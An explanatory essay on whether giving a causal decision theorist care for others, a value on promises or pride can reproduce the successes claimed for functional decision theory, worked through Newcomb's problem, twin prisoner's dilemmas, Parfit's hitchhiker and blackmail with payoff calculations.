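# Can giving an agent care for others settle a dispute between decision theories?

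## The disagreement about rational choice and the proposal to change what the agent wants

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she cannot be sure what her choice will bring. The usual answer is that she should maximise expected utility, a weighted average of how much she values the possible outcomes. Philosophers who accept that answer still disagree about a small family of cases, most of which involve someone who can predict the agent's choice or who reasons exactly as she does. The three competing theories are causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). Defenders of FDT, the newest, argue that agents who follow it end up better off. In 2018 the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replied that a designer could get much the same benefit by building an agent who follows CDT but wants different things. Such an agent might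 care about other people, or be too proud to give in to a threat.

### Utility, dominance and the three theories

A utility function ranks outcomes numerically by everything the agent cares about, which can include more than her own interests. Schwarz, in *A desire that thwarts decision theory*, starts from the supposition that a decision theory should put no strong constraints on people's ultimate desires, so one person may value personal wealth and another may value being benevolent and wise. Material payoff is only what an outcome brings the agent in years, money or offspring, before she counts any concern for others or for principle. Utility and material payoff are the same for someone who wants only money, but they differ for nearly everyone else. They are easy to confuse because a writer can use dollar signs for utilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence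 Research Institute, who introduced FDT under that name, explain in a footnote to *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) that dollars stand for subjective utility throughout.

To find the expected utility of an act, the agent takes each possible outcome, multiplies its utility by the probability that it would come about if she acted that way, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o, if a) × U(o)

Here a is the act, o ranges over the outcomes, and U is the agent's utility function. All three theories accept the formula, but they disagree about how to interpret "if a", that is, about what the agent should hold fixed and what she should let vary when she imagines performing each act.

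Sometimes she can choose without using probabilities. An option strictly dominates another if it is better whatever the rest of the world is like, and weakly dominates it if it is sometimes better and never worse. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes it, each player gets more by defecting whether the other cooperates or defects, so defection strictly dominates. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

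Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. An agent who follows it evaluates an act by imagining that she does it and that only the things it would affect change, while everything else, including the past, stays the same. In *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, Schwarz reports an exact version from the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel. In this version, a state of affairs counts towards the value of an act if it already obtains and would go on obtaining if the agent acted, or if it does not obtain and the act would cause it to. An act is not valued more highly merely because it is a sign of something good.

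Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that, taken as evidence, gives the highest expected utility. P(o, if a) is the conditional probability of the outcome given the act, so every correlation between them counts, even if the act does not cause the outcome. The stock objection is the smoking lesion, an example set in a world where smoking harms nobody, but a certain lesion makes people love smoking and also, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. On its standard formulation, EDT recommends abstaining because smoking is evidence of the lesion, and so of cancer, even though abstaining does nothing about the lesion. Defenders of EDT have replies to this objection, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who use the example against EDT, call the example badly confused.

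Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other's answer, but it would be odd to imagine the correct answer being different on only one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, and it also holds between an agent's decision and a competent prediction of it. When an FDT agent imagines choosing differently, she therefore imagines the prediction changing too. She doesn't imagine the lesion changing, because a lesion computes nothing about her decision, so she smokes, as a CDT agent would.

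An FDT agent has to consider what would be true if a mathematical function gave an output that it does not give, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from such a logical impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this and say that how to discover these logical dependencies is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The philosopher William MacAskill is more critical, and calls FDT a "promissory note" in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. The cases below avoid most of this problem by stipulating a twin, or a predictor who models the agent's reasoning.

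### Four cases

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969, presents an agent with two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor with a 99% record put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B, and she has since left.

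An EDT agent reckons that taking only box B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, and so she takes one. A CDT agent notes that box B is already full or already empty. Whatever the chance that it is full, her choice leaves that chance alone, and the second box adds $1,000 either way. She takes both, and usually goes home with $1,000. An FDT agent arrives at the same two sums as the EDT agent, because she treats the predictor's model of her as another place where her own reasoning runs. (If the predictor went by something cruder, such as a tendency of Scots to take one box and the English to take two, then on MacAskill's reading FDT would side with CDT.)

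The CDT agent relies on dominance. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that each way of imagining alternatives has its own dominance principle. Taking both boxes dominates if one holds the contents of the box fixed, but not if one holds fixed the match between choice and prediction. They therefore think the appeal to dominance just restates CDT. That seems right, but it leaves open which of the two an agent ought to hold fixed.

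In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she expects the agent to take only that box after seeing that both are full, and the agent now sees that both are full. Here EDT switches to recommending both boxes, because the agent can already see the million and its choice gives no further evidence about what box B contains. Taking both is worth $1,001,000, while taking only box B is worth $1,000,000. FDT still recommends taking only box B.

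The twin prisoner's dilemma is a prisoner's dilemma against someone who reasons exactly as the agent does, with no causal link between the two choices. In Schwarz's version, from *On Functional Decision Theory*, the police hold Twinky and her clone. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Schwarz stipulates that neither cares what happens to the other. Confessing saves Twinky one year if her clone is silent and five years if her clone confesses, so it strictly dominates. Two CDT agents confess and serve five years each, while two EDT or two FDT agents stay silent and serve one year each.

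Yudkowsky and Soares use money instead of prison terms. Two cooperators get $1,000,000 each and two defectors $1,000 each, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and her twin gets nothing. Defecting now gains exactly $1,000 whatever the twin does. This makes it easier to see the connection to Newcomb's problem that David Lewis pointed out in 1979, since the twin's cooperation corresponds to the million in the opaque box. The twin need not be a perfect match. With Schwarz's prison terms, an EDT agent prefers silence once the chance that the other prisoner makes the same choice exceeds about 71%. With the dollar figures, a chance just over 50% is enough.

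In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once she has reached the city, should she pay?

Once in the city, a CDT agent sees that paying can no longer get her anything. An EDT agent already knows that she is safe, so she would learn from paying only that she is $1,000 poorer. Neither would pay. If they know this about themselves, neither can sincerely promise in the desert to pay, and the driver will probably leave them there. An FDT agent pays, because the driver's judgement in the desert depended on what her decision procedure would recommend in the city. If the driver errs one time in a hundred in each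 direction, the expected loss is $10,990 for someone who would pay and $990,000 for someone who would not.

The last case, from Schwarz, is blackmail. Donald has committed an indiscretion and Stormy has found out. If she demands hush money and he refuses and exposes her, both of them suffer. Paying hurts him less, and Stormy can work this out, so it is in her interest to blackmail him. Schwarz adds that Stormy predicts Donald's reaction very reliably but not infallibly, so even a man who would refuse may face a demand. Donald is also certain that he will never be in a similar situation again, so he has no reputation to gain by refusing.

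Yudkowsky and Soares give a version with figures, which they credit to Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). The blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Once the program is running, CDT and EDT agents compare a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pay. An FDT agent compares being someone who pays with being someone who refuses. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from a refuser 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the FDT agent refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter. The two costs are equal at an error rate of 0.1%, and above that the FDT agent pays too.

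| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, box B opaque | Take both boxes | Take only box B | Take only box B |
| Newcomb's problem, both boxes visibly full | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Take only box B |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Confess | Stay silent | Stay silent |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city | Keep the $1,000 | Keep the $1,000 | Pay the driver |
| Blackmail by a good enough predictor | Pay | Pay | Refuse |

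In every row, agents disposed to make the FDT choice tend to fare better than those disposed to make the CDT choice, at least if we count how often each kind of agent finds a full box or gets a blackmail letter. An older view in decision theory accepts this, holding that in some situations it would be better to be irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. Their argument from success is that if people who follow FDT get more of what they want, it would be strange for some other theory to be the correct account of rational choice. Schwarz doubts that the success is so clear, because someone who already holds the blackmailer's letter does better by paying.

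### Schwarz's proposal

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, and his post explains why he recommended major revisions and why he thinks the theory is wrong. He concedes that cases like Blackmail and the twin dilemma raise an important issue. The examples are artificial, but situations with a similar structure arguably come up often, and did in our evolutionary past. He therefore asks whether evolution should have favoured creatures who make the supposedly irrational choice.

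Schwarz answers that there is another way to get creatures who refuse blackmailers and cooperate with their twins: "The trick is to tweak the agents' utility function." Suppose Twinky cares about her clone's prison sentence as much as her own. Silence is then the dominant option, by his reckoning, and a CDT agent will choose it. Or suppose Donald has a strong sense of pride and would rather take Stormy down with him than submit. Exposing her then maximises his expected utility, and if Stormy knows this, she has no reason to approach him. Both agents choose the act whose causal consequences they like best, without having to consider what would follow if a mathematical function gave a different output.

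The post leaves out Parfit's hitchhiker, but the proposal extends easily to that case. If we give the hitchhiker a strong dislike of breaking her word, she will pay on arrival while still following CDT.

Schwarz writes that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. He does not present the idea as new, and refers readers to Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and a chapter of Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions*. He acknowledges that his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, opaque or transparent, but accepts this because such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours. He also allows that purely selfish agents in our world might do better over a lifetime by following FDT. The main objection came from a LessWrong writer who uses the name Heighn, and who argues in *A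 Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* that the cases specify the utility function, so changing it creates a new problem without solving the original.

### Two questions, and what it would take to dissolve the dispute

Much of the argument over this proposal conflates two questions. The first is which act is rational for an agent with given wants. In that question, her utility function is a fixed part of the case, like the prison terms and the predictor's record. The second is which wants a designer should give an agent. Here the designer chooses the utility function and needs a separate standard for judging the result, such as the agent's material payoff. The agent's own utility cannot be that standard, because a designer could then succeed by producing an agent who is delighted with whatever happens to her.

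Someone can answer the two questions differently without contradicting himself. Schwarz thinks that Twinky, as he describes her, should confess, but also that an engineer would do well to build agents who stay silent. MacAskill draws a comparison with chess. Checkmate settles who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly, and needs rules of thumb about openings and the value of rooks. Similarly, a standard for judging acts may be a poor guide to making good agents. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear whether they are judging acts or agents, although the claim that FDT gets the most utility depends on it.

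Not everyone separates the question of which choice is rational from the question of what kind of agent to be. In an exchange about functional decision theory (FDT), the blogger omnizoid maintains in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that decision theories are not about what kind of agent one wants to be, and that nobody disputes that one-boxers are better off on average. A commenter replies that one should drop the word "rational" and ask what real-world effects one is trying to achieve. Heighn disagrees with omnizoid in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, saying that decision theories are about what kind of agent to be. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the wider debate as at an impasse and takes up the suggestion that the two camps are trying to do different things.

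Some of FDT's defenders came to the subject as designers. Soares and Fallenstein were looking for an idealised procedure that artificial systems could approximate. A designer can change either the rule by which an agent chooses, as FDT proposes, or what the agent wants, as Schwarz proposes. If Schwarz's proposal works, an engineer has a reason to leave the rule alone. That would not by itself show that a selfish Twinky ought to confess. Schwarz already believed that she ought to, and he does not argue that his proposal shows it.

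There seem to be two ways that changing what an agent wants could go further and dissolve the dispute between the theories. CDT, EDT and FDT might recommend the same act in every case for agents with suitable wants. Or they might still disagree, but only in cases that never come up or have stakes too small to matter. Schwarz's agent does not meet the first condition, since she still takes both boxes where an FDT agent would take one. Schwarz relies on the second condition for the cases where the theories still disagree, and so on a claim about how rare such cases are. That claim has to hold for the caring agents he proposes to build. If agents who care about others also meet twins and predictors often enough, with something they care about at stake, then neither condition holds.

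## How caring about the other player changes the twin prisoner's dilemma

Schwarz wants Twinky to care about her clone's prison sentence as much as her own. To work out what that does to her choice, and whether she could manage with less, let her utility be her own material payoff plus some fraction of her clone's:

U = own payoff + α × other's payoff

The number α is her care weight. At 0 she is indifferent to the other player, and at 1 she counts a year of the other's prison term as much as a year of her own. Economists say that someone who cares about the other player has social preferences, a term CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* uses for preferences that depend on what happens to other people as well as on one's own payoff.

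The formula counts the other player's material payoff and ignores how she feels about it. People who care about each other also care about each other's happiness, but including this doesn't change the players' choices if both have the same α below 1. Each player's happiness then equals their own payoff plus α times the other's happiness. Solving these two equations together gives each player (own payoff + α × other's payoff) / (1 − α²), which ranks the outcomes in the same order as the original formula.

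### How much care makes cooperation dominant

Game theorists label the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma T (the temptation to defect against a cooperator), R (the reward for mutual cooperation), P (the punishment for mutual defection) and S (the sucker's payoff, for cooperating with a defector). T is the highest, followed by R, P and S. A player with care weight α values the outcomes like this:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
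|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | R + αR | S + αT |
| She defects | T + αS | P + αP |

Cooperation strictly dominates if it is better in both columns. When the other player cooperates, it is better if R + αR > T + αS, which rearranges to

α > (T − R) / (R − S)

When the other player defects, it is better if S + αT > P + αP, or

α > (P − S) / (T − P)

Each fraction is what the agent gives up by cooperating divided by what the other player gains. She cooperates if she cares enough about the other player to give up that much for each unit the other gains.

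In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the twin dilemma, cooperating costs the agent $1,000 and gives her twin $1,000,000, whatever the twin does, so the ratio of cost to benefit is 0.001 in both cases. This calculation treats the dollars in their example as money. Suppose she values a dollar for her twin at one cent of her own. If her twin cooperates, cooperating is worth $1,010,000 to her and defecting $1,001,000. If her twin defects, cooperating is worth $10,010 and defecting $1,010. Cooperating is better in both cases, so CDT now recommends it, as EDT and FDT already did. A designer who expected only dilemmas like this one could therefore make the agent almost entirely selfish, and CDT would still recommend cooperating.

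Schwarz's prisoners need a much higher α. If we count years in prison as negative payoffs, T is 0, R is −1, P is −5 and S is −10. If her clone stays silent, Twinky prefers silence to confessing once α exceeds 1/9, but if her clone confesses, α must exceed 1.

| What the two prisoners do | Twinky's utility, α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | −1 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Only Twinky confesses | 0 | −5 | −10 |
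| Only her clone confesses | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both confess | −5 | −7.5 | −10 |

If Twinky cares equally about herself and her clone, she minimises the total years they serve. If her clone confesses, she is indifferent between her options, because the total is ten years either way. She serves all ten if she stays silent, and they serve five each if she confesses. Schwarz's claim that equal care makes silence the dominant option is therefore true only of weak dominance. This correction is small, because a CDT agent who gives her clone any chance of staying silent will stay silent herself. She has no reason to prefer silence only if she is certain that her clone will confess.

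Still, the tie depends on the exact sentences Schwarz chose. If a prisoner who stayed silent alone served nine years instead of ten, any care weight above 0.8 would make silence strictly dominant. If she served eleven, the weight would have to exceed 1.2, so even equal concern would not be enough. With equal concern, Twinky would then confess if she expected her clone to, because ten years between them is better than eleven. In general, equal concern makes cooperation strictly dominant only where each extra cooperator raises the combined payoff, that is, where 2R > S + T > 2P. Many prisoner's dilemmas fail that condition, because the definition fixes only the order of the four payoffs.

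A prisoner's dilemma therefore does not require perfect selfishness. In the story that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the two prisoners care much more about their own freedom than about each other's welfare, so they may still care somewhat about each other. With Schwarz's prison sentences, confessing remains strictly dominant for anyone whose care weight is below 1/9.

The dependence on size is also relevant to experimental results. Capraro (2013), in *A Solution Concept for Games with Altruism and Cooperation*, reports that rates of cooperation in one-shot games vary with the payoffs, and infers that people don't simply divide into selfish and prosocial types. A fixed care weight would produce some of that variation, because the same person would cooperate in a game where it meant giving up little enough and defect in one where it meant giving up too much. Capraro gives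 altruism only a marginal role, however. He proposes that players forecast how the game would go if they formed coalitions, and act on the best forecast.

### Between selfishness and equal concern

Most people who care about someone else care about that person less than they care about themselves. For Twinky, that means a care weight (α) between 1/9 and 1, where neither option dominates. At α = 0.5, she prefers to stay silent if her clone stays silent (−1.5 against −5) and to confess if her clone confesses (−7.5 against −10).

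A game with this structure is called a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can catch a hare alone. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. This game has two Nash equilibria in which neither player randomizes. In the first, both prisoners stay silent, and in the second, both confess. Both prisoners prefer the first, but a prisoner whose partner confesses does better to confess too.

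What CDT recommends now depends on how likely Twinky thinks it is that her clone will stay silent. Call that probability p. Silence is worth −(1 + α)p − 10(1 − p), and confessing is worth −10αp − 5(1 + α)(1 − p). Silence comes out ahead when

p > 5(1 − α) / (4(1 + α))

At α = 0.25, Twinky has to be more than 75% confident. The threshold falls to 5/12, or about 42%, at α = 0.5, and to about 18% at α = 0.75. It approaches zero as α approaches 1, so a Twinky who cares almost as much for her clone as for herself needs very little confidence in her.

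The value of p depends on which way Twinky is leaning, because she knows that her clone reasons exactly as she does. Whether she leans towards silence or confessing, she has reason to think that her clone is leaning the same way, which makes that option look even better. CDT endorses either conclusion once she has reached it. Two CDT agents who half-care about each other and know that they are twins can therefore both confess and serve five years each, though both would have preferred to serve one.

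When an agent who follows EDT or FDT faces an exact twin, she stays silent at every care weight α from 0 upwards. She compares only the two outcomes in which they choose alike, and mutual silence, worth −(1 + α), is better than mutual confession, worth −5(1 + α).

So the theories can still disagree after the change, though more mildly than before. CDT used to forbid silence whatever Twinky believed about her clone, and now it allows silence if she is optimistic enough about what the clone will do. But for all three theories to recommend the same act, the agents must care about each other more than Schwarz's example suggests, or there must be some guarantee about what they expect of each other.

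Care also makes an EDT agent more willing to stay silent when the other prisoner is only a rough match. With a care weight of α = 0.5, the chance of matching choices she needs in order to stay silent falls from 71% to about 45%, which is below the 50% she would get with a stranger tossing a coin. The required chance is exactly one half at α = 3/7. Above that same care weight, a CDT agent who thinks silence and confession equally likely will stay silent. The thresholds agree because EDT and CDT use the same expected-value calculation when the choices are uncorrelated.

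Economists have long known about this change from one game to another. Amartya Sen described both games in 1967, in a discussion of how much a society should save and invest. Hammond restates them in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (2008). Sen's isolation paradox is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In his assurance problem, cooperating is the best response if everybody else cooperates, and defecting is better otherwise. When the care weight of Schwarz's prisoners rises past 1/9, their game changes from the two-person form of the isolation paradox to the assurance problem.

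Hammond thinks a utilitarian should want to turn every isolation paradox into an assurance problem, and modifying the players' preferences is one of the methods he considers. In an assurance problem, Sen's second game, the players would be glad to cooperate, but each wants to be assured that the others will. Moderate care does not provide this assurance, so a designer still has to give her agents grounds for trusting each other.

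Hammond also notices a difficulty with large groups. Suppose people value others following a cooperative rule, measured by the proportion who do. One person among millions makes almost no difference to that proportion, so defecting may well remain dominant for her however much she values it. Hammond avoids this by assuming that utility jumps when the last person conforms, which is mathematically convenient but hard to believe of anyone. Caring about other people's payoffs avoids the problem, provided that one person's cooperation does the others appreciable good.

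### How much care other games need

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, propose a general measure of how much care is enough. In any game, they add to each player's payoff a share of all players' combined payoff, including her own. The game's selfishness level is the smallest share at which some equilibrium is also a social optimum, meaning an outcome with the highest combined payoff. Apt and Schäfer cite Robert Axelrod's advice in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) to promote cooperation by teaching people to care about the welfare of others.

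To calculate the selfishness level, Apt and Schäfer start from a social optimum and consider each way a single player could gain by departing from it. They divide her gain by the resulting loss in the combined payoff. The largest of these ratios is the share needed to keep every player at that optimum. If there are several suitable optima, the selfishness level is the lowest such share. In Schwarz's dilemma, Twinky saves herself one year by confessing when her clone stays silent, but their combined sentence rises from two years to ten, so the ratio is 1/8. Since the combined payoff already includes the player's own, a share of s corresponds to a care weight of s/(1 + s), and a share of 1/8 gives the familiar weight of 1/9.

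The table converts some of their results into care weights. The figures for the twin dilemmas follow from the same method.

| Game | Selfishness level | Care weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| Twin dilemma, Yudkowsky and Soares's figures | 1/999 | 1/1000 |
| Twin dilemma, Schwarz's figures | 1/8 | 1/9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with n players | c/(b(n − 1) − c) | c/(b(n − 1)) |
| Public goods game with n players | (1 − m/n)/(m − 1) | (n − m)/(m(n − 1)) |
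| Traveler's dilemma | (k − 1)/2 | (k − 1)/(k + 1) |
| Tragedy of the commons | infinite | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma with n players, cooperating costs a player c and gives every other player b. Adding players makes cooperation easier, because each player's cooperation benefits more people. In the public goods game, players pay into a pot, which is multiplied by m and divided equally among them. Adding players makes cooperation harder in this game, because each contributor gets back less of her own money. If the pot doubles, four players need a care weight of 1/3 to contribute, but a hundred need nearly 1/2. Whether moderate care is enough in a large group therefore depends on whether each player's cooperation gives everyone else a fixed benefit or a share of a fixed total.

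In the traveler's dilemma, how much players must care about each other to cooperate depends on the size of a bonus. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If they name the same number, each receives that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower number, with a bonus of k added for the player who named it and k subtracted for the other. Selfish players have an incentive to undercut each other down to 2. With a bonus of 2, a care weight of 1/3 is enough to keep both at 100. With a bonus of 50, they need a care weight of about 0.96.

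In the tragedy of the commons, players reach the best outcome for the group only if they care about each other as much as themselves. Each player takes a fraction of a shared resource, and the more they take in total, the less each unit is worth. Starting from the total use that is best for the group, a player who takes a tiny bit more gains almost exactly what the others lose. If she gives their losses even slightly less weight than her own gains, she will find some small amount of overuse worthwhile. Apt and Schäfer get the same result for two standard models of competition between firms. A designer who picks a care weight to suit the twin dilemma may therefore find it too low in other games, and these games are less artificial than a dilemma against one's clone.

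The selfishness level is also a weaker standard than a causal decision theorist may want, because it requires only that some equilibrium be optimal. In Schwarz's game, it is the care weight at which mutual silence becomes stable, whether or not mutual confession remains stable too. Apt and Schäfer consider a stricter measure that requires every equilibrium to be optimal, but they don't find it very promising because it is so often infinite. In their example, both players get 1 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. If each expects the other to choose B, neither can improve the outcome by switching alone, however much they care about each other. Schwarz's prisoners have a similar problem, since mutual confession remains an equilibrium even when α is 1.

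### When care makes matters worse

More care has so far looked harmless at worst, and a theorem by Apt and Schäfer partly supports this. If a social optimum is an equilibrium at one level of care, some social optimum is still an equilibrium at every higher level. But the theorem doesn't rule out care creating new problems, and it doesn't apply when no social optimum is an equilibrium yet.

Suppose a mother can either support her adult son or not, and he can either work or idle. Each chooses without knowing what the other will do. The mother's payoff comes first in each pair.

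| | Son works | Son idles |
|---|---|---|
| Mother gives nothing | 10, 10 | 10, 0 |
| Mother supports him | 9, 12 | 2, 17 |

The mother and son do worse in total when they care moderately about each other than when they are selfish or devoted. If both are selfish, she gives nothing, he works, and their combined payoff is 20. If each has a care weight of 0.6, her weighted payoff is higher when she supports him, whether he works (16.2 against 16) or idles (12.2 against 10). With her support, his weighted payoff is slightly higher if he idles (18.2 against 17.4). Before weighting, she then gets 2 and he gets 17, a combined payoff of 19. He goes back to work only if the care weight is above 5/7, which raises the total to 21.

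Kenneth Corts argued for a general version of this in *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2006). People who care about others, but less than about themselves, can produce lower total welfare than selfish people would. He also argued that altruism can create coordination problems that selfish people don't have.

O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi" is a well-known example of a coordination problem that comes from love. A wife sells her hair to buy a chain for her husband's watch, while he sells the watch to buy combs for her hair. Say that selling lowers the seller's own payoff by 1, and that a gift raises the partner's payoff by 2 if the partner still has the thing it goes with. A selfish couple would both keep what they have. If each cares about the other's payoff as much as their own, each wants to sell if the other keeps and to keep if the other sells,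 so they need one to sell and the other to keep.

Now suppose that the couple are twins in the decision theorist's sense, who reason exactly alike and so cannot choose differently. An EDT or FDT agent sees that both selling would leave each of them worse off than both keeping, and keeps. A CDT agent with equal concern sells whenever she thinks the chance that the other will sell is below one in four. If she starts out confident that the other will keep, she decides to sell. Then she realises that the other has probably reached the same decision, which is a reason to keep, and so on. Selfish twins made the same choice under all three theories, so in this case caring for each other makes the theories disagree.

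Business ethicists have also discussed O. Henry's story. In 1999, Kay Mathiesen proposed an "Altruist's Dilemma" as a variation on the prisoner's dilemma. *The Altruists' Dilemma* (2004), a response article, objects that her game does not deal with altruism in a full sense and that she misreads O. Henry. The objection about the story has some merit, since its narrator calls the couple the wisest of all who give gifts, and counting only the lost hair and watch leaves out what they got from giving. That count is still the right one for a designer who has chosen material payoff as her standard of success.

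Altruists can also lose by caring too much. Suppose two people get 3 each if neither makes a sacrifice and 1 each if both do, while a person who sacrifices alone gets 0 and her partner gets 4. If each cares only about the other, sacrificing strictly dominates, and they get 1 each, where two selfish people would get 3 each. Under the formula for α, this happens only when each counts the other's payoff more than three times as heavily as her own, so a designer who stops at equal concern avoids it.

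Care can also do harm by weakening threats. B. Douglas Bernheim and Oded Stark argued in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (1988) that altruism can leave family members worse off, in part because it limits the punishments they can credibly threaten. People who deal with each other repeatedly often cooperate because each expects the other to retaliate if they don't. Someone who would hate to see her brother suffer may be unable to convince him that she would retaliate.

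The same care for the other player is a handicap in blackmail. A victim who cares about his blackmailer has even more reason to pay than a selfish one, because he also minds how exposure would hurt her. It doesn't help much if she cares about him, because she still does better by taking his money unless her care weight reaches 1. Donald needs something other than care, such as the pride Schwarz gives him.

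## How valuing promises and pride changes the hitchhiker and blackmail cases

Care does not help much with Parfit's hitchhiker either. By the time the agent chooses whether to pay, the driver has already brought her to the city, so paying only transfers $1,000 from her to the driver. The driver's gain is worth α × $1,000 to her, so she keeps the money if her care weight α is below 1 and is indifferent if it is exactly 1. In the twin dilemma with the same stakes, a weight just above 0.001 was enough to make her give up $1,000, because doing so brought her twin $1,000,000.

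If she gave the driver's welfare less weight, she might still pay if the driver were poor and a dollar did the driver three times as much good as it did her. But then she would not pay a rich driver, and a rich driver who could tell this would leave her in the desert.

### Keeping a promise

Suppose instead that she dislikes breaking her word. Let h be her integrity term, the disutility she attaches to breaking a promise whatever else follows from it, measured in dollars. CDT has room for such a term, since Schwarz takes the consequences that a CDT agent weighs to be "broadly understood", and one result of keeping the money is that she has broken a promise. Keeping it is now worth −h to her and paying is worth −$1,000, so she pays once h is at least $1,000, with a tie at exactly that figure. If she also cares about the driver, she needs less integrity, namely (1 − α) × $1,000. (Some theories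 tell an agent to keep promises like this one without valuing them, but here only her wants have changed.)

The promise-keeper does exactly as well in money as an FDT agent. If the driver correctly judges 99% of true promises and 99% of false ones, she loses $10,990 on average and a promise-breaker loses $990,000, as before. She loses less on average than the promise-breaker whenever the driver's accuracy exceeds about 50.03%. She also never suffers the disutility h, because she never breaks the promise.

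The size of h limits how much an agent can sincerely promise. If h is $1,000, she cannot sincerely promise $5,000, so a driver who asks for that much will leave her to die, although she would gladly have paid it to be rescued. In *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (1991), Nozick observes that others can count on a principled person to resist temptations to deviate, though not necessarily extremely great ones. To let the hitchhiker promise anything up to the value of her life, the designer would have to set h near $1,000,000. But that agent would also give up nearly a million dollars to keep a promise to return a library book, unless the designer had taught her which promises matter.

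The integrity term also has no effect when nobody has made a promise. Suppose the driver doesn't ask for a promise and just predicts whether the hitchhiker will hand over $1,000 on arrival. An FDT agent still pays, but our promise-keeper has made no promise, so the term gives her no reason to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that paying the driver is exactly equivalent to taking one box in Newcomb's problem with both boxes visibly full. They suggest that people may judge the two cases differently because a hitchhiker who keeps her money betrays someone who saved her life, and they regard this as a reason to distrust the intuitions. But for an agent who values keeping her word, a promise to the driver is a real difference between the cases, so she can pay the driver and still take both boxes.

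### Refusing a blackmailer

Blackmail needs an integrity term attached to a different act, giving in to a threat. Let p be the blackmailer's demand and L what exposure would cost Donald. Paying is worth −p − h to him and refusing is worth −L, so he refuses if

h ≥ L − p

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and exposure would cost the victim $1,000,000, so he needs pride worth $999,000 to him in order to refuse. That is nearly a thousand times the value the hitchhiker needed to place on integrity to pay the driver. A smaller demand makes refusal harder, because refusing saves the victim less money while exposure costs him just as much.

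Schwarz argues against FDT with an extreme example in which a single payment of $1 would save the victim from ruin. He thinks it would be insane not to pay. He puts no figure on ruin, but if it is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a CDT agent needs pride worth $999,999 to refuse.

Would such pride be good for him? Suppose the blackmailer approaches people she expects to pay and leaves the others alone, and that she misjudges either kind with probability ε. A refuser then faces a demand with probability ε and loses L, while a payer faces one with probability 1 − ε and loses p. The refuser does better on average only if εL < (1 − ε)p, or

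ε < p / (L + p)

The threshold is about one in a million for a demand of $1 and a loss of $1,000,000. If the demand is $1,000, it rises to just under the 0.1% found earlier on the assumption that a payer always receives a demand.

| How often she misjudges people | Refuser's average loss | Payer's average loss, $1 demand | Payer's average loss, $1,000 demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10,000 | $0.99 | $990 |
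| 1 in 10,000 | $100 | $1.00 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | $0.10 | $1.00 | $1,000 |

The same calculation applies to an FDT agent who refuses, since exposure harms her as much as it harms a proud man. But she refuses only if the blackmailer is accurate enough. A commenter named James argued in a 2022 comment on Schwarz's post that an FDT agent will pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Schwarz agreed that she might, but replied that she would still refuse to pay even $1 to some highly reliable, though imperfect, blackmailer. Both are right, but on these figures Schwarz's example needs a blackmailer who is wrong less than once in a million times.

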